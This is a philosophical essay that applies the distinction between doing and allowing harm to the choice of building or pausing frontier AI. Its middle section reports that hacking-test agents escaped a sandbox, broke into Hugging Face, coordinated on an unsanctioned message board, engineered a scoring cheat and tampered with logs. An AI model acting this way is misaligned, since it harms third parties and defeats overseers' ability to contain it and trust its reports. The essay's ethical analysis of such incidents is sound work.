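# Doing and allowing harm to future people in building or pausing frontier AI

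## Doing harm, allowing harm, and the choice to build or pause

Moral philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Doing harm means being its source, as when one pushes someone into a river. Allowing harm means failing to prevent it when one could have, without being its source, as when one walks past someone drowning. Many people think doing harm is worse, and this view readily applies to frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. A company that builds a dangerous system seems to do something to the people who will live with it, whereas a company that holds back seems only to leave those people without whatever good the system would have brought.

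### Rescue and the two asymmetries

The standard example comes from Philippa Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), which tells two stories about a party in a jeep hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide. In the first, they hear of one person in some other danger but don't have time to save him as well, so they drive on and leave him to die. In the second, which MacAskill and Mogensen call Rescue in *The Paralysis Argument* (2019), one person is stuck on the narrow road to the beach, and the jeep can get through only by driving over him. If the party stops, the five will drown, but he will be safe, since only the jeep threatens him. Although driving on saves five people and leaves one dead in both stories, Foot thinks the party may drive on in the first but not in the second, and most readers agree.

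One explanation is that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. The literature calls this asymmetry the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. If it holds, the reason against killing the man on the road is stronger than the reason against letting someone drown, and perhaps stronger than the reason against letting five people drown.

Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the doing/allowing asymmetry, noticed that it cannot by itself explain the usual verdict in Rescue. Driving on kills one person but also actively benefits five others, and the asymmetry doesn't settle how much a benefit weighs. Suppose, for illustration, that a death one causes counts 10 against an option and a death one allows counts 1. Driving on then has 10 against it and stopping has 5, so the party should stop. But if saving a life also counts 10 in favour, the five lives saved give driving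 on 50 in its favour, and the party should run the man over. To restore the usual verdict, a life saved must count for less than 1, or less than 2 if the five are not counted both as deaths allowed and as lives saved.

So Rescue also requires what MacAskill and Mogensen call the harm/benefit asymmetry, the claim that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to give an equal benefit. Together, the two can support a constraint against doing harm, which makes doing harm wrong even when it would produce more good overall.

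Neither asymmetry specifies how much more good is needed to justify doing harm. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism*, points out that the harm/benefit asymmetry can forbid killing one person to save three and still permit killing one to save billions, because the benefit is then so much larger than the harm. The lack of a threshold hardly matters in a case involving five people on a beach, but it matters a good deal for frontier AI, whose supporters and critics both talk about the whole of humanity.

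### Harmful sequences and rights

To explain what makes someone the source of a harm, Foot starts from the way a coroner says what a person died of. We think of a death as the result of a particular sequence of events, and we can ask who started it. I am the agent of someone's death if they died of poison that I put in their glass, but ordinarily not if they died of a disease and I failed to send medicine.

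Foot developed this account over several papers. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described two ways of allowing harm, and a later footnote added a second way of doing harm. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, sets out the resulting four relations, partly with Jonathan Bennett's examples of a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. Someone who pushes the vehicle initiates the sequence that destroys it. Someone who shoves it again when it is about to stop sustains the sequence. Someone who kicks away a rock that would have stopped it enables the sequence, and someone who could have put a rock in its way but lets it roll forbears to prevent the sequence. Foot counts initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as allowing it. Other philosophers dispute her treatment of enabling most, because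 removing a barrier, such as a safety net under a falling man, can look very much like killing him. Woollard thinks the account is incomplete without an explanation of what makes a person's conduct part of a sequence.

The sequence need not have begun when the agent chooses. Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, described a man who usually stokes his aged neighbour's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends instead. The neighbour dies. It would be odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger when the man left, yet the man only allowed the death. Quinn meant this as an objection to Foot. The survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* answers that what matters is whether the sequence is suitably independent of the agent, not when it begins, though it concedes that "suitably" still needs explaining. The answer seems right as far as it goes, and it means that one can allow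 a disaster that has not yet begun, such as a pandemic in the next century.

Two of Foot's smaller examples bear on technologies that people build for good ends. She thinks we may not manufacture a substance that would save many people if we know that doing so will expose one person to deadly fumes, even if the poisoning is only a side effect. She also thinks we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even when the fire would kill more people than the flood, but we may divert an existing flood to a place where fewer people will drown. She uses the same idea to explain why someone may switch a runaway tram from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Some people find that explanation insufficient, because the person at the switch does kill the one. Frances Kamm replies that the distinction between doing and allowing harm still matters in this case, because nobody thinks one may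 turn the tram when there are five people on each track.

Foot explains why this matters morally by distinguishing negative rights, which are rights against interference, from positive rights, which are rights to goods or services. Special circumstances can override either kind, as when people pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading, but interfering with someone usually needs more justification than withholding help. The man on the road has a negative right not to be crushed by the jeep, while the man whom the party drives past has at most a claim to be helped, which the claims of the five override.

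This leaves open why negative rights should be the stronger ones. Quinn's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2025) quotes at length, starts from a person's say over his own body. If morality treated killing and letting die alike, the man on the road could refuse to let others destroy his body only when he stood to lose more than they stood to gain. But in those cases the balance of losses and gains would protect him anyway, so his say would never make a difference. Quinn concludes that his body would seem "to belong to the human community", for use as the general interest required. For it to be his, his say must sometimes prevail over the greater needs of others.

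Quinn's argument gives good reason to have some protection that holds even when overriding it would do more good overall, but weaker reason to choose this particular protection. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that one could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body, and nothing in Quinn's reasoning picks out negative rights as specially worth respecting. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, accepts that there is a gap and tries to fill it. She argues that something is mine only if I am protected against other people's actions and needs intruding on it, and that a rule against doing harm, together with a permission to allow it, gives me that protection.

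### Distinctions that are easy to confuse with it

The most common confusion about doing and allowing harm is to treat the distinction as one about intention. An heir who watches a child drown because he wants the money intends the death but only allows it. A driver who runs over someone he never saw kills that person without intending to. So although no AI developer intends a catastrophe, a developer who brings one about may still have done harm.

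How certain a harm is also doesn't determine whether someone does it or allows it. A poisoner who adds small doses to a victim's meals, with a 20% chance that they will not be fatal, still kills the victim if the poison works. The only person able to water a plant allows it to die by leaving it dry, even though its death is then guaranteed. The size of a risk matters to whether one may take it, but a company whose system had only a small chance of going badly wrong could not claim on that basis that it would merely be allowing the harm.

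Avoiding killing people tends to be easier than saving them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives exceptions in both directions. Throwing someone a life preserver takes a second, while a driver whose brakes have failed may have to cling to a tree with all his strength to keep his light vehicle from rolling into a pedestrian.

The difference between moving and staying still comes closest to matching the difference between doing and allowing harm, but philosophers have invented cases in which the two don't match. Foot remarked that an actor who stays at home on opening night spoils the play and does not merely allow it to be spoiled. Someone who telephones a lawyer to cancel a donation that would have saved a starving child takes action, but seems only to let the child die. In one of Bennett's examples, a person finds himself sitting on another's chest and suffocates her by keeping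 still. Stopping an AI programme may likewise take a great deal of activity, and letting one run may take none, so whether someone moved would be a poor guide to whether they did harm.

The definitions of doing and allowing harm also should not settle which acts are wrong. If "doing harm" meant "harming wrongly", the asymmetry would be true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Killing in self-defence can be permissible, and parents who let their children starve act appallingly even though they only allow the harm.

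### The case against the distinction

The best-known attack comes from medical ethics. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, objects to the doctrine that a doctor may let a terminally ill patient die but may never give a lethal injection. To test whether killing is in itself worse than letting die, he compares two cases that differ only in that respect. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, and he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones would gain in the same way and goes into the bathroom planning to drown his cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Rachels thinks Jones could not defend himself by saying that he only let the boy die. He concludes that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally in itself, and that typical killings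 seem worse because murderers usually act from greed, while doctors who withhold treatment usually act from kindness.

Kamm doubts that the two men are on a par. Suppose someone could bring the child back to life, but only by killing the man responsible. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. This test may not persuade a reader who saw no difference between the men to begin with. The malice in both stories may also obscure any smaller difference, an objection by Trammell that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* records.

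Quinn replies that the asymmetry concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. His reply therefore does not depend on finding a difference between Smith and Jones. The police, for example, need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home without permission, but when they break in without justification, their conduct is no better than the citizen's and may well be worse. In the same way, an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad. Foot similarly argues that Jones violates a duty to care for children that is, in his circumstances, as serious as the duty not to drown them.

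Quinn's reading seems the better answer. Smith and Jones have no excuse, but the people who argue over building and pausing AI all offer justifications. The asymmetry between doing and allowing harm is supposed to matter in cases where there is a justification to offer, so Rachels's pair is a poor guide to their dispute. But if a pause turned out to have no adequate justification, then on Quinn's reading the people responsible for it could not excuse themselves by saying that they had merely allowed the harm.

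Kagan agrees with Rachels's conclusion but questions his method. The argument assumes that a factor that matters anywhere must make the same contribution everywhere, but moral factors may not combine by addition. One could also construct a matched pair in which the killing seems far worse, and the same reasoning would then prove the opposite.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by the goodness of their outcomes, reject the asymmetry. They think the jeep should go over the man, other things being equal, because five people live and one dies. They can also point out that the asymmetry excuses failures to prevent harm, such as the failure of rich countries to prevent the deaths of millions of children from malnutrition and measles. Even McMahan (1993), who works on the details of the distinction in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, finds it hard to believe that how a person acts on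 one occasion could matter more than the whole life that the act would save.

Bennett analysed the distinction between doing and allowing harm and concluded, very roughly, that a person does harm when most of the ways he could have behaved would have avoided it, and allows harm when most of them would not. If the distinction is no more than that, hardly anyone would think it deserves moral weight. Bennett suspected that we disapprove more of killing than of letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid. But his analysis gives odd results. In one of Quinn's cases, dust will close an electric circuit and set off a bomb unless Henry moves. Almost any movement would prevent the explosion, so Bennett has to class Henry's sitting still with killing.

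Giving up the distinction also creates problems. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, morality would then have to be either far more permissive than we suppose, letting us kill to protect our own projects, or far more demanding, requiring constant sacrifice to save other people's lives. Samuel Scheffler argues that consequentialism is unstable for another reason. In his view, holding people to moral requirements at all means treating them as responsible for regulating what they do, which already gives special weight to what they do over what they merely let happen. These arguments don't refute a determined consequentialist, who may be ready to accept the demanding option and would judge building and pausing only by their expected results.

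### The simple claim

Building here means training and releasing AI systems more capable than any now available. Pausing means not building for a time, either by a developer's own decision or because a government forbids it. In practice, a pause needs someone with the power to order it. *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) calls on every developer to state publicly who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent, and whether the decision would hold if competitors carried on. An industry-wide pause would need much more. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would halt work before anyone trains a dangerous system, by limiting computing power and research into better algorithms. The paper says a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might still not be enough.

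On the simple view, building a dangerous system imposes a risk of harm on later generations, while pausing merely lets them go without benefits or leaves them exposed to dangers that AI might have removed. Given the two asymmetries, building on this view needs a much stronger justification than pausing, and expected benefits that only just outweigh the expected harms are not enough.

Kamm's account of letting die gives this some support. She argues that a person we let die loses only the life he would have had through our help, and that he has a weaker claim on us to that life than to what he has independently of us. A medicine that will exist only if some laboratory builds the system that discovers it looks like a benefit people would have only through others' help.

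But the claim is simple because it follows Rescue in assuming a single agent. The jeep has one driver, and who lives depends on whether he brakes. When a developer releases a model, any harm also depends on what users do, and if the developer stops, its rivals may continue. When a government imposes the pause, it forbids work that others would have done, and preventing others from helping may be more like removing a barrier than like declining to help.

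The claim also needs a neutral baseline, an agreed situation with which to compare an outcome before calling it a harm or a forgone benefit. Rescue has one, because the man on the road is safe if the jeep stops. Where the baseline is open to argument, people's judgements shift with the wording. In the early 1980s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Offered a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everybody, 72% took the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, 78% gambled. Some philosophers suspect that the doing/allowing asymmetry is nothing more than this dislike of losses. Kamm answers with a version of Rescue in which poisonous snakes are about to overrun a town. A driver is taking five healthy people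 to hospital for a protective drug, and one healthy person blocks the road. All six stand to lose their lives, yet it still seems wrong to run over the one. This shows that the asymmetry is not only a matter of wording, but it does not supply a baseline for AI, where people disagree about whether a world that pauses is safe or is already losing lives that it could save.

The claim also assumes that the same people will exist whichever choice is made. The man on the road exists whether or not the jeep stops, so it is clear whom the driver would harm. But a decision about AI that changes daily life for millions will also change who meets whom and when they have children. Some of the people whom a dangerous system eventually hurts would therefore never have been born without it. Philosophers call the question of how an act can harm people who owe their existence to it the non-identity problem.

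## A developer releases a model that goes on to cause harm

The driver in Rescue steers the jeep that kills someone. A developer has much less control over its model. It trains the model and sets it a task or sells it to users, and the model then takes many steps that nobody chose individually. If one of those steps hurts someone, the developer may say that the model or the user did the harm, and that the company at most failed to stop them. If that defence works, building a dangerous model would often count as allowing harm, and the first half of the simple claim, that building does harm, would often be false.

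### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). The agents, copies of a model working through tasks on their own, were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and said that its system had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Californian broadcaster KQED noted that Hugging Face had detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

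Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the hacking test. They then spent days looking for ways to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

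In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, readers quoting the full report point out that the investigators could not query the model mainly responsible and relied on GPT-5.6, a minor participant, to analyse the transcripts. The findings are therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of how their training had inclined them to do it.

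California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up the profits from them. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta said at a press conference that OpenAI had built dangerous models, tested them without adequate controls and failed to contain them. He also rejected the notion that "we can pass off the blame to machines". OpenAI's spokesman answered that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about California's choice of defendant, but it doesn't affect who was the source of this break-in.

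Bonta's list mixes things that OpenAI did with something that it failed to do. The failure doesn't show that OpenAI merely allowed the break-in, though a defender of the company could argue that a missing safeguard was the cause. A man who lights a bonfire without clearing the dry grass around it burns down his neighbour's barn, even though clearing the grass would have stopped the fire. A passer-by who sees the fire coming and doesn't clear the grass only allows the barn to burn, because he didn't light the fire.

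### A chain of substantial facts

Woollard turns this thought about the bonfire into a test. She asks whether a chain of "substantial" facts leads from someone's behaviour to the harm, as Blair (2015) explains in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her book. A fact is substantial if it is about some change or addition to the world. Facts about what is the case are substantial, but facts about what is not the case usually aren't, unless they go against what people normally presuppose. If the chain is unbroken, the person does harm. If the behaviour contributes only through a fact that isn't substantial, it is a mere condition of the harm, and the person allows the harm.

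If Bennett's vehicle on the slope has a driver inside, the push, the rolling and the fall connect whoever pushes it to the driver's death, and all three are positive facts. Kicking away the rock matters only because it leaves no rock in the way, and it isn't surprising for a stretch of hillside to have no rock on it. Woollard therefore agrees with Foot that whoever kicks it away allows the death. Her verdict changes if the driver had put the rock there to protect himself. She counts the absence of a barrier as "relatively substantial", and so able to be part of the chain, if the barrier belonged to the victim, if a third party had legitimately authorised it to protect the victim, or if the victim has a claim to it that doesn't rest on need.

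On this account, OpenAI seems to have done the harm. It trained the models and started the agents, which broke into Hugging Face's servers. Any Hugging Face defense they got past belonged to the victim, so getting past it doesn't break the chain from OpenAI's actions to the harm. The gap in OpenAI's own sandbox is harder to classify, because the sandbox belonged to OpenAI and a gap is an absence. If the gap has to be a link in the chain, it is substantial only because people presuppose that a company testing hacking agents has sealed its sandbox.

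It would be awkward if the verdict depended on that. Blair illustrates the problem with a case from Woollard's book. A woman fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her car. A thief steals the car, cannot brake on a steep hill and dies. Intuitively she has done harm, and the theory can explain why, since people expect cars to have brakes. But suppose that owners in her neighbourhood regularly remove the cables and thieves know it. The missing cable would then surprise nobody, and the theory seems to imply that she merely allows the death. Bonta says that the Hugging Face attack was one of "80 known incidents", a figure that The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) repeats. If escapes became routine, nobody would presuppose that a sandbox was sealed. Each escape would then look more like something the developer had allowed, yet surely a developer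 can't improve its moral position by letting its agents escape more often.

Another of Blair's cases is closer to what happened in July. Someone pushes a car down a slope, the rolling car triggers a landslide, and the landslide washes away the rock that would have stopped the car. The driver's death depends on the absence of an ordinary rock, yet whoever pushed the car clearly killed the driver. Woollard suggested to Blair a way to distinguish this from simply removing a rock, which is to ask what would follow if a stranger had moved the rock at the last minute instead. The death would still depend on the push, but it would no longer depend on someone whose only part was to remove the rock. OpenAI is in the position of the person who pushed the car, because even if the hole in the sandbox had come from a fault in another firm's software, the break-in would still have depended on OpenAI's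 decision to run agents that it had told to hack.

Blair still objects that a stabbing also kills through an absence. The blade stops blood from reaching the brain, and if the blood had stopped for some unrelated reason, the death would not have depended on the stabbing. Woollard could say that a heart without blood is contrary to normal presuppositions, but that raises the brake cable problem again. The theory probably needs repair. But Blair's counterexamples are all cases in which someone plainly does harm and the theory doesn't easily classify it as doing harm. They give a developer no reason to think that it merely allowed what its agents did.

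### The train that acts for its passenger

Woollard's chain leaves out what the developer wanted from the system, which Quinn thinks can matter. On his view, people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action and allow harm when it is an inaction, but the action can be an object's. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you are riding a train towards drowning people you want to save when you notice someone tied to the tracks ahead. You could stop the train, but you don't, because you want to reach your destination. Quinn thinks that you kill the person on the tracks, even though you don't move, because the train acts as your agent in taking you where you want to go. He thinks you would not have killed anyone if you had left the train running for some other reason and would not have minded someone else stopping it.

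The train is a useful comparison because critics often accuse developers of leaving a system on. But OpenAI's position in July differed from the passenger's. It had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company, and it would presumably have been glad if a stranger had stopped them from getting into Hugging Face. It also didn't know where they had gone. So its failure to stop them during the attack was probably not a doing in Quinn's sense. But OpenAI had also built the models and set them running, which was a separate action. That action helps to explain the break-in whether or not anyone could have stopped the models later.

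A company that has released a model can be in a position much closer to the passenger's. Suppose it learns that the model leads a small share of its users into serious harm, but keeps the model running because switching it off would cost too much revenue. The company wants the activity that causes the harm to continue, and would object if someone else stopped it. The same would be true of a company that had bought the model rather than trained it.

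The company may want the useful conversations and not the harmful ones, just as the passenger wants to reach the drowning people and doesn't want anyone crushed. Quinn's test still counts against the passenger because he can't reach them without going over the person on the tracks. The test therefore counts most against a company that can remove the harm only by withdrawing its product. If a repair would remove the harm, and the company would welcome one, the model is not serving the company's purposes when it hurts people.

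A weakness of the test is that it depends on the passenger's state of mind. If two passengers were equally able to stop the train and neither did, Quinn would say that one kills and the other only lets die because they wanted different things. That makes the distinction look much like the one between intended and unintended harm, and philosophers usually try to keep the two separate. The test is still a helpful guide to when inaction is no excuse, but it would be risky to rest a developer's whole defence on what it privately hoped for.

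### When someone else chooses

Unlike cars and trains, the agents in July at least appeared to make decisions. The readers' discussion of METR's report quotes an agent that stayed out of the attack because it judged the activity malicious, and mentions another that vetoed a plan to manipulate people. If some agents could decline, perhaps the ones that went ahead made a choice, and perhaps that choice intervenes between OpenAI's actions and the harm.

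Woollard once considered whether bringing about harm through another person's voluntary action might not count as harming. Quinn suggested that the asymmetry between doing and allowing should not cover harms that are remote from our actions and more directly traceable to the wrongdoing of people closer to the harm. MacAskill and Mogensen think both suggestions confuse morality with how we use words. Saying that Charles Manson killed many people is misleading because it suggests that he held the knife, but nobody misunderstands the statement that Stalin killed millions. Foot, too, says that having someone killed is not strictly killing him but seems morally just the same. MacAskill and Mogensen also appeal to the example of an arms dealer who supplies a murderous dictator.

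These examples show that another person's free act doesn't always break the causal chain, but it may still do so in cases without Stalin's orders or the dealer's foresight. A driving instructor whose pupil deliberately runs someone over ten years later, for example, has not killed anybody. The woman with the brake cable is somewhere in between, because the thief freely stole her car but did not choose to crash it.

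The agents at OpenAI fall on the developer's side of that range, even if one grants that they chose freely. An arms dealer doesn't make the dictator cruel, but the agents' readiness to cheat presumably came from how OpenAI had trained them and what it had asked them to do. According to the same readers, the full report estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs in the test could not be broken in the intended way, so many agents were working on tasks that had no honest solution. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate what "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. If investigators can trace the motive back in this way, then the developer caused the agents' choice as well.

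A developer has far more control over a model's character than parents have over a child's, though its understanding of the result is limited. It can train the character towards a purpose, run 1,200 copies of it and set them all to work on hacking. This weakens the objection that parents also form their children's characters, yet don't commit the crimes of their grown-up children.

A developer has a better defence when the harm comes through a human user. Florida opened a criminal investigation after two people died in a shooting at Florida State University that investigators linked to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. In June 2026 the state filed a separate civil suit alleging that the chatbot's design is dangerous. OpenAI says that ChatGPT merely provided factual information in the Florida State case, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders*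 (2026). British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a different shooting, at a school, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

British Columbia's complaint is about allowing harm. The attacker caused the harm, and the province says OpenAI could have helped prevent it but did not. Florida's civil complaint is about doing harm, since a dangerous design is something a company makes. OpenAI's reply would be good if the killer already had his plan and got from the chatbot only what he could have found in any library. The more the chatbot contributed to the plan, for instance by encouraging him or solving a problem that would have stopped him, the weaker the reply would be. So a user's free choice doesn't automatically clear the developer, but it can greatly reduce the developer's part in the harm, or turn the complaint into one about failing to step in.

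### Victims born a century later

The people who matter most to the dispute over building or pausing frontier AI are not yet born, and a long chain of events will link a model's release to any harm they suffer. Suppose a model released this year introduces a subtle flaw into the software that runs a city's water supply, later engineers build on that software, and people die when it fails in 2126. The delay doesn't make this a case of allowing harm, just as someone who plants a bomb with a hundred-year timer still kills the people who die when it explodes.

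However, a longer chain has more links that could be insubstantial facts. If each link independently had a 1 in 100 chance of being insubstantial, a chain of 300 links would have only about a 5% chance of having none that were. It seems to follow that we hardly ever do harm to distant generations, however much we contribute to the harm they suffer.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case they call Mystery Box. An illusionist invites you on stage, where an opaque box contains a machine. All he knows about how it works is that it has millions of mechanisms. But he tells you that if you press the button on top, the machine will run, and when it finishes, the person in the middle of the front row will be dead. If you press the button and she dies, you have clearly killed her. It would be absurd to object that, with so many mechanisms, at least one link was probably insubstantial, and that you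 therefore probably just let her die.

They leave open whether the mistake is in the reasoning about probabilities or in the requirement that every link be of the right kind. Blair's landslide suggests that the requirement is at least part of the mistake, because it causes problems even in a well-understood chain of four or five links.

But the contents of the box matter. If the machinery ends in a blade, starting it still kills the woman. But suppose it makes a series of telephone calls, and the last one cancels a payment you were about to make for the medicine that keeps her alive. This is very like the telephone call that cancels a donation to a starving child, which seems only to let the child die. We feel sure about the closed box because we are making a sensible guess about what is inside. When someone starts a machine and a healthy member of the audience drops dead, the machine has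 almost certainly killed her.

We can't make the same guess about people in 2126. A model's release might kill some of them through flawed software and leave others without a hospital that their city would have built if the money had gone elsewhere. Mystery Box shows that not knowing how a harm comes about is no reason to classify it as allowed rather than done. But it doesn't show that everything that follows from a release is the developer's doing. If that were true, we would all be doing harm to remote generations whenever we ran an errand.

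However, a developer that can't tell whether it would be causing harm or allowing it should not assume it would only be allowing it. On the illustrative scale, where a death one causes counts 10 and a death one allows counts 1, a future death with an even chance of being either counts 5.5. The asymmetry therefore matters even for very long causal chains, provided that the developer has some reason to expect more deaths from releasing the model than from holding it back.

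Woollard's rule about barriers also becomes harder to apply, because people who do not exist yet cannot own the barriers that protect them. Some barriers still qualify because a third party has authorised them for the victims' protection. Governments maintain flood defences and vaccine stocks partly for later generations, for example, so a system that destroyed these would be doing harm. But the difficulty of making a biological weapon protects everyone, although nobody owns it or set it up. A model that explains how to make one adds something to the world, and Woollard's chain could run through the explanation, even if removing the difficulty might by itself seem like taking a stray rock off the hillside. Someone would still have to choose to make the weapon, so the developer's best defence would again be the free act of a user.

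### Risks that come to nothing

Nobody knows whether any existing model will hurt people a century from now, but a developer may already be exposing them to that risk. California's suit is partly about this kind of exposure. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk, and he is suing without waiting for that harm to occur. If it never occurs, it is less clear that OpenAI will have wronged anyone other than Hugging Face.

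The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk can itself be a wrong, because it takes away safe options and so limits a person's autonomy. If I lay traps in a wood, you can no longer walk there safely. You have lost that option even if you never go in, or go in and miss every trap.

The opposing view is that a risk matters only because of the harm it might lead to. MacAskill and Mogensen's treatment of uncertainty, which they take from the philosopher Seth Lazar, fits this view well. They rank an act's possible outcomes by how strongly our moral reasons favour them, with doing harm counting more than allowing it, and then weight each outcome by its probability. On the 10-to-1 scale, a 1% chance of killing someone counts 0.1 against an act, while a 5% chance of letting someone die counts 0.05. The first risk is worse to take, even though death is five times less likely. Someone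 who takes it without good reason chooses wrongly even if no one dies. But the reasons against the choice all come from the possible death, and the calculation includes no further wrong to a person who was put at risk and survived.

This has the advantage of explaining why we may cross the road. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, observes that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. If every imposed risk wronged everyone exposed to it, we would all be wronging each other constantly. A defender of Oberdiek's view could answer that risks below some cut-off are too small to matter, but MacAskill and Mogensen show that no single cut-off will work. Suppose that pressing a button would give you a modest benefit, and that the chance of it killing one person is just below the cut-off. Before pressing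 it, you learn that it would kill a million people with the same probability. You obviously need to think again, so how small a risk must be to be acceptable depends on how much harm it threatens.

Häggström gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. He compares the release of AI models with the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear detonation. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and concluded that this was very unlikely, but added that further work was highly desirable. The test went ahead. In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 even though its technical report said that the risks needed further research. The report had concluded that the model probably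 could not yet replicate itself and gather resources on its own.

Trinity is a hard case for both views of risk. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so in one sense the test put nobody in danger of that and made no one's safe options unsafe. Yet if the physicists' evidence was too thin, they were wrong to go ahead. Oberdiek's argument supports that conclusion only if an option counts as unsafe whenever the available evidence indicates danger, even when the danger is not real. The weighted calculation avoids this problem because it uses what the physicists knew at the time. But it gives the people of 1945 little ground for complaint, and many of them would probably have felt entitled to complain if they had found out. The most plausible conclusion is that the wrong, if there was one, was recklessness. Recklessness is a good enough reason to stop someone beforehand, but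 a much weaker reason to say afterwards that they harmed anybody.

One difference between the two cases is that developers take the risk repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than survival, although each developer could truthfully say its own contribution was small.

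Häggström's taxi driver at least asks his passengers. Medical ethics would require something similar, but the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that if everyone affected by a large engineering project had a veto, nobody could build anything. He adds that a rule without a veto isn't informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead, from voters who understand the risks and can make AI a central issue in an election. That would answer much of the complaint on behalf of people alive today, but it would do little for people born in 2126, who have no vote.

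## A developer stops while its rivals continue

Pausing looks most like allowing harm when a company decides on its own to stop. The company doesn't prevent anyone else from building, and it withholds only its own product. If people later die of a disease that its next model would have helped to cure, the disease kills them, and the company has at most failed to help. It therefore seems to have much less to justify than a company that keeps building.

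But if a developer stops to avoid doing harm, one of its rivals may do that harm instead. The developer has also usually released models already, and those keep working after it stops.

### If we don't, someone else will

A developer that expects a rival to build the same system may doubt that it would be the source of any harm. One way of separating doing from allowing seems to support that doubt. If I hold someone's head under water until he dies, he would have lived if I had not been there. If I walk past someone who is already drowning, he would have died even if I had not been there. So perhaps people do harm only when the harm would not have happened in their absence. A developer with an equally capable rival would then merely be allowing any harm its system did.

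Howard-Snyder's example of Franz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, refutes this. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home, his friend Hans would have done it in the same way and at the same time. The victim would have died anyway, yet Franz obviously killed him. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness to step in doesn't make what Franz did any less wrong.

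Howard-Snyder uses a similar case against Bennett, who thinks that a person does harm when most of the ways he could have behaved would have avoided it. An assassin called Sassan is about to shoot Victor, and a second assassin, Baxter, will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Most of the things Sassan could do would end in Victor's death, so on Bennett's analysis Sassan doesn't count as doing harm, even though he shoots and his bullet kills Victor. Bennett replied that Victor would otherwise have died a little later, and that Sassan does bring about the earlier death. Howard-Snyder then changed the case so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at the same moment.

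Bennett's reply doesn't save his analysis, but timing matters more in AI than it does for Victor. A rival six months behind would cause any disaster six months later, and governments could use that time to prepare. Even on Bennett's analysis, the leading developer would be responsible for the harm coming early. Kamm usually judges what someone has done by asking what would have happened if they had not intervened, but she makes an exception for harms that something else would have caused anyway. Franz and Sassan show why she needs this exception.

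The arms dealer in MacAskill and Mogensen's Arms Trader case is in much the same position as a developer whose rivals will continue if it stops. In the full version of the case, you know that if you refuse to sell weapons to the dictator, he will buy them from a less scrupulous competitor. MacAskill and Mogensen think you should still refuse. The same number of civilians will suffer, but you will not have taken an active part in harming them.

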